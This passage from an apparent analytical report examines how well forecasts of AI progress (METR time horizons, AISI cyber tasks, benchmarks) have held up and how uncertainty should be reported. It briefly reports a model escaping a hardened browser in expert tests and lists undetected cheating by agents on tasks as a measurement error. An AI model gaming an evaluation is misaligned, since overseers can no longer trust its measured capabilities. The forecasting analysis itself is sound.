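Forecasters have often revised their estimates of the speed of progress upward. AISI put the doubling time for its cyber tasks at 8 months and later revised it to 4.7, after which new models exceeded even the faster trend. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. In its early 2026 update, the AI Futures Project cut its median estimate of the current doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Estimates can also shift when the measurements change. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

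The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's November study of Anthropic found that one index of the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. METR also made a very uncertain estimate, reported by Infobae, that AI use caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On those numbers, AI alone would have raised the speed by a factor of about 1.7, well above Greenblatt's forecast. But METR judged that the total speed-up could have been as low as 1.3. With the same 80 percent share, AI's part would then be about 1.24, which is inside his range. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

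Errors in width are harder to separate from the other two kinds of error, because a range can miss only if its centre is off. Hypermind's software contributed to the misses in 2022 by capping how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without the cap his MMLU range might have contained the result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. In the XPT, the experts' ranges for MATH and MMLU were narrower than the superforecasters', but the experts gave the outcomes more probability because they expected higher scores.

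The conformal method gives a rough idea of how wide a range for next year's benchmark score should be. Nine of the table's forecasts have a median, a lead time of about a year and an outcome in percent of tasks solved or classified correctly. These are Hypermind's four forecasts for 2022, its MMLU forecast for 2023, and those for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Their errors, measured as ratios of odds, were 1.03, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 2.4, 2.8 and 7.0. An 80 percent range uses the eighth smallest error, 2.8, so a median forecast of 50 percent would have a range from 26 to 74 percent. A 90 percent range uses the largest error, 7.0, which came from the MATH forecast for 2022, and would run from 13 to 87 percent for the same median.

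### Are forecasts of AI progress too slow?

The table has 18 resolved forecasts whose direction of error is known. Twelve outcomes came in higher or earlier than expected, and six came in lower. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, twelve or more outcomes would come in higher or earlier 12 percent of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence of bias, and it is weaker still because some outcomes appear more than once.

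The 2022 MATH score was 38 percentage points above the median forecast, and the 2025 Cybench score was 20 points above. The largest benchmark miss in the other direction was 7 points, on SWE-bench Verified. Sudden jumps have therefore caused much larger forecast errors than disappointing results have. A range that extends further above the median than below it would have fit these results better than a symmetric one, at least for benchmarks far from their maximum score.

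Forecasts have also been too high often enough that a simple rule, such as always expecting more progress than forecast, would not work. Cotra's 2025 benchmark forecasts were mostly too high. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it found that progress had been slower than in the scenario. In November 2026, Zvi judged METR's findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the same scenario. Both assessments can be right because they concern different measures and dates.

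A larger dispute concerns forecasts about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's horizon greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete. He reports that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at 80 percent success, grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. This is strong evidence against using METR's trend to forecast ordinary research work. METR's newer tests also support this conclusion. Newsroom America reports that when models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. Naam's data don't show that METR's horizon itself grew more slowly than expected, because that horizon applies to clearly specified tasks that a program can score.

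Forecasts of general AI have moved in both directions too. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. But the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028 in less than a year. If forecasters had assumed a constant chance of arrival each year, the passing of time alone would explain less than twelve of those sixteen months. They probably also came to expect slower progress, or a longer wait before a system met all the question's conditions.

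It is too early to judge predictions that growth in time horizons will soon slow. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November update still found exponential growth on some tasks, but the slowdown could come in 2027.

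### Shared causes and selective outcomes

The record contains less evidence than its number of rows suggests, because the forecasts are related. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the IMO, so the four surprises there partly have the same cause. The AI Digest benchmarks are also strongly correlated. If the correlation between misses were 0.5, its five benchmark forecasts would carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The forecasters were not fully independent either. Lifland forecast for Hypermind and later helped build the AI Futures Project's models, and some XPT participants had read about Steinhardt's first results before giving their final answers.

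The respondents don't represent AI researchers in general. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Although half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, the group as a whole underestimated revenue by almost half. Respondents who expected AI to reach that level by 2030 did about as well as those who gave later dates.

People may also be more likely to write about forecasts that failed in an interesting way. Steinhardt's contest, the XPT and the AI Digest survey avoid much of this problem because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and published hits as well as misses. The scattered forecasts from 2026 are more prone to it. Cotra, for example, revisited her time-horizon forecast ten months early because a new model had made it look too low. She probably would not have written about the forecast if it had still looked reasonable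 in March.

The outcomes used to score forecasts can be incomplete, revised later or missing. The RE-Bench result for 2025 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The Cybench result covered 39 of 40 tasks. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3 percent for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6 percent, which doubled the gap between the forecast and the outcome. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework during the year, so the question about its persuasion rating never resolved.

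Untested models are a particular problem for time horizons. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the list still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR publishes only estimates it considers reliable, and the strongest models are the hardest to measure. The highest published horizon can therefore be below the highest true one, which makes forecasts that were too low look more accurate than they were.

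## What a report of uncertainty should state

Vague wording can make a forecast as hard to check as a missing range. "Too early to tell", for example, fits every outcome. Recent publications by METR, AISI, OpenAI and an international group of experts contain both statements that later evidence could contradict and statements that it couldn't.

### Which statements could turn out wrong

Since May 8, 2026, METR's chart of time horizons has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR publishes its code and data, so readers can recompute each horizon, and a test with longer tasks could show that an estimate was wrong. But no result could contradict the notice, because METR doesn't say how large the error might be. Its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is more specific. But that looks like a lower bound,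 and the confidence interval started at 8.5 hours. It would be clearer to give 8.5 hours as the lower bound and no upper bound.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states the conditions of its estimate in one sentence. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's setup and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. Another laboratory could check the estimate by building similar tasks, applying the same limit and counting the successes.

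AISI is vaguer about the trend. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above its estimated trend, in which time horizons double every 4.7 months, and AISI considers it "too early to tell" whether the pace has changed. That is a fair judgment from two models, but AISI should also state what later results would settle the question. After a one-time jump, later models would stay about the same factor above the old trend, whereas with a faster pace the gap would keep growing. If the new doubling time were three months, the gap would grow by a factor of 1.7 in six months and 2.7 in a year. A few months of data would therefore not be enough if each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two. AISI would also need longer tasks, because Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

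In August 2026, OpenAI had to judge whether its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level.

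That phrase describes OpenAI's evidence and fits a 2 percent chance as well as a 90 percent chance. It could not have been contradicted whether Astra turned out to meet the threshold or not. The same is true of "may meet", the wording OpenAI used on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not commit itself to the view that Astra meets the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer. It had also turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

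Outsiders could dispute the September finding, though OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". If OpenAI had given a probability in August, readers could have compared it with that finding. Repeated comparisons of this kind would show whether the company tends to warn too early or too late. The August announcement also included commitments that people with access could check, such as pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

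The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, covers a much wider range of outcomes. It presents four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 that the OECD developed and considers plausible: progress stalls, slows down, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The scenarios have no probabilities, and the experts found little consensus on which is most likely. Almost any outcome would fit one of the four. A government can still use them to check whether a plan would work in each scenario, but not to decide how much to spend on each.

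Other forecasts in the same publication are easier to check. For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach 55 percent accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027. Another forecast is that AI will complete software projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028 if the 80 percent time horizon, which was about 30 minutes at the time, keeps doubling every seven months. A model reached an 80 percent horizon of about three hours in May 2026, well ahead of that schedule. Since the condition failed, the forecast is void rather than wrong, but anyone who relied on it would have expected this progress later than it came. A conditional forecast is much more useful if it also gives a probability for its condition.

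### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reduces vagueness by attaching a range of probabilities to each likelihood term. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out its rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The last column of the table applies the scale to a chain of five steps, where each term describes the chance that a step happens given that the earlier ones have.

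| Term | Probability | Chance that all five steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 59–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 13–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 0.4–13% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 0–0.4% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–0.001% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | practically 0% |

If a risk report called each of five steps "likely", readers would learn almost nothing about how likely the whole chain is. If it gave a probability for each step, they could at least multiply them to estimate the probability of the whole chain.

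The ranges also overlap, since an event with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A forecaster stays within the scale even if every event they call "likely" happens, so a record of outcomes can show that "likely" was too strong but never that it was too weak. Borderline cases are also hard to judge because the categories have "fuzzy boundaries", according to *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, a page from a Canadian climate report that uses the same scale. Printing the forecaster's own number next to the word avoids both problems.

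The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability, on five levels from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. A separate rating is useful in AI forecasts because equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. An agent that passes 6 of 10 runs and one that passes 600 of 1,000 both have an estimated success rate of 60 percent, but a few more runs could easily change the first estimate.

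Readers can misjudge uncertainty even when a report is careful. One of METR's main authors on the time-horizon method says that many people overstate the precision of its horizons. METR gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, but that author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Writing "about 5 hours" would imply less precision. News coverage can also make a cautious statement sound firmer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) referred in August to "a designation" that had prompted OpenAI to act, although OpenAI didn't designate Astra as Critical until September.

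### The dispute over METR's chart

Critics say that METR's chart hides its wide intervals. They point out that the chart cut off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and the critics consider it obviously more capable.

A METR staff member agreed in the comments that the intervals are large and said the real fix is probably to present the uncertainty better. The staff member added that differences between models are generally significant.

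A chart of time horizons should print the upper bound next to an arrow wherever an interval extends past the plot, because a reader can't judge the horizon of Opus 4.6 from an interval with its top missing. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference between two models, so comparisons need another panel that shows the ratio of their horizons with its own interval.

A chart can also show more than one interval for each model. AISI draws two bands, one for the middle 50 percent of a model's resampled results and one for the middle 95 percent, so readers can see both where the results cluster and how widely they spread. METR's page also lets readers view each model's success curve, but shows no interval around it.

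### Matching the bound to the decision

Which part of a range matters depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Suppose a plan costs *U* for every unit by which it turns out too low and *O* for every unit by which it turns out too high. The plan with the lowest expected cost then uses the quantile

*q* = *U* / (*U* + *O*)

If planning too low is as bad as planning too high, the right choice is the median forecast. If planning too low is 19 times as bad, the right choice is the 95th percentile.

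An invented example shows how one forecast can lead to different decisions. An evaluator measures a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours for a software agent called Agent K, and forecasts the horizon it will measure for the version on sale eight months later. Doubling every four months would bring the horizon to 16 hours, while doubling every seven months would bring it to about 9.

Each test has a 95 percent margin of a factor of two, which is a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. Because the two tests share tasks, their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and the error in the comparison is 0.56 doublings. The improvement from one version to the next also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. Together these give

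√(0.56² + 0.5²) = 0.75 doublings

A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or a factor of 2.35, in each direction. It runs from 7 to 38 hours at the faster pace and from 4 to 21 hours at the slower one.

A company choosing projects to test the new version on loses about as much by picking ones that are too easy as by picking ones that are too hard, so it can plan around the central estimates and try jobs that take a person 9 to 16 hours. But it shouldn't expect its savings to grow in proportion to the horizon. METR points out in its clarifying note that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work.

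Agent K's developer has promised to strengthen security before the measured horizon reaches 32 hours. Both central estimates are far below that, but the chance of exceeding it is 9 percent at the faster pace and 0.7 percent at the slower one. If preparing would entirely prevent a loss 50 times as large as the cost of preparing, then preparing is worthwhile when the chance is above 2 percent. Giving the faster pace a weight of 16 percent is enough to reach that level, so the developer doesn't need to settle which pace is right before acting.

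An upper bound also has to come from a test that lets the agent do its best. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Its published horizons are therefore suitable for following a trend but too low for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

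A contractor wants to let the new version fix bugs that take a person 30 minutes, without review, and has promised clients that at least 90 percent of the fixes will be right. With a logistic success curve of slope 0.8, the success rate would be 94 percent for a 16-hour horizon and 91 percent for a 9-hour one. At the lower end of the slower forecast, it would be only 83 percent. The contractor should keep reviewing the fixes until trials on its own bugs show that the agent gets at least 90 percent right. Without the promise, the contractor could use the average success rate and accept some failures if the savings outweighed them.

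People can also disagree about what to do when they accept the same forecast and face the same options. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance gives a decision-maker little information about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend setting triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and making forecasts that compare different policies.

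### A model report

The table shows a completed report for Agent K. The report's revision log gives both the old and new values when a figure is corrected. METR's dated list of updates omits them in its entry for March 3, 2026, which records only that METR corrected a mistake affecting its measurements.

| Item | Entry for Agent K | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and success rate | The 50 percent time horizon of the version on sale on September 1, 2027, as measured by the evaluator | A horizon at 80 or 99 percent success would be much shorter. |
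| Task population | 150 software tasks from 60 families, taking people 5 minutes to 80 hours and scored by a program, with at most 20 million tokens per run | The same agent could have a very different horizon on other work or with another token limit. |
| Kind of interval | 90 percent prediction interval for the published estimate | A confidence interval for the trend would be too narrow to contain 90 percent of new results. |
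| Sources of error included | Choice of tasks, luck between runs, and uneven improvement between versions | Readers who want to widen the range need to avoid counting an error twice. |
| Sources of error omitted | Errors in the human times, the shape of the success curve, undetected cheating, and any pace other than the two below | The real uncertainty is larger than the range, and readers should know why. |
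| Result if horizons double every four months | 16 hours, with a range from 7 to 38 | Keeping this result separate lets readers apply their own weight to the faster pace. |
| Result if horizons double every seven months | 9 hours, with a range from 4 to 21 | An average of the two results would hide how much depends on the doubling time. |
| Lead time | Eight months, from January 1 to September 1, 2027 | Errors grow with lead time, so a fair comparison needs forecasts made equally far ahead. |
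| Resolution rule | The first estimate published by December 1, 2027, using version 3 of the task suite; runs with cheating count as failures, and any estimate over 40 hours counts as "above 40" | Fixing the rule in advance stops anyone from choosing a convenient outcome, and the treatment of cheating alone can change a horizon several-fold. |
| Revision log | March 1, 2027: corrected a scoring fault, which lowered the starting horizon from 4 to 3.6 hours and the two forecasts from 16 to 14 hours and from 9 to 8; the January forecasts remain on record | Readers can tell corrections from changes of mind and can still score the original forecast. |
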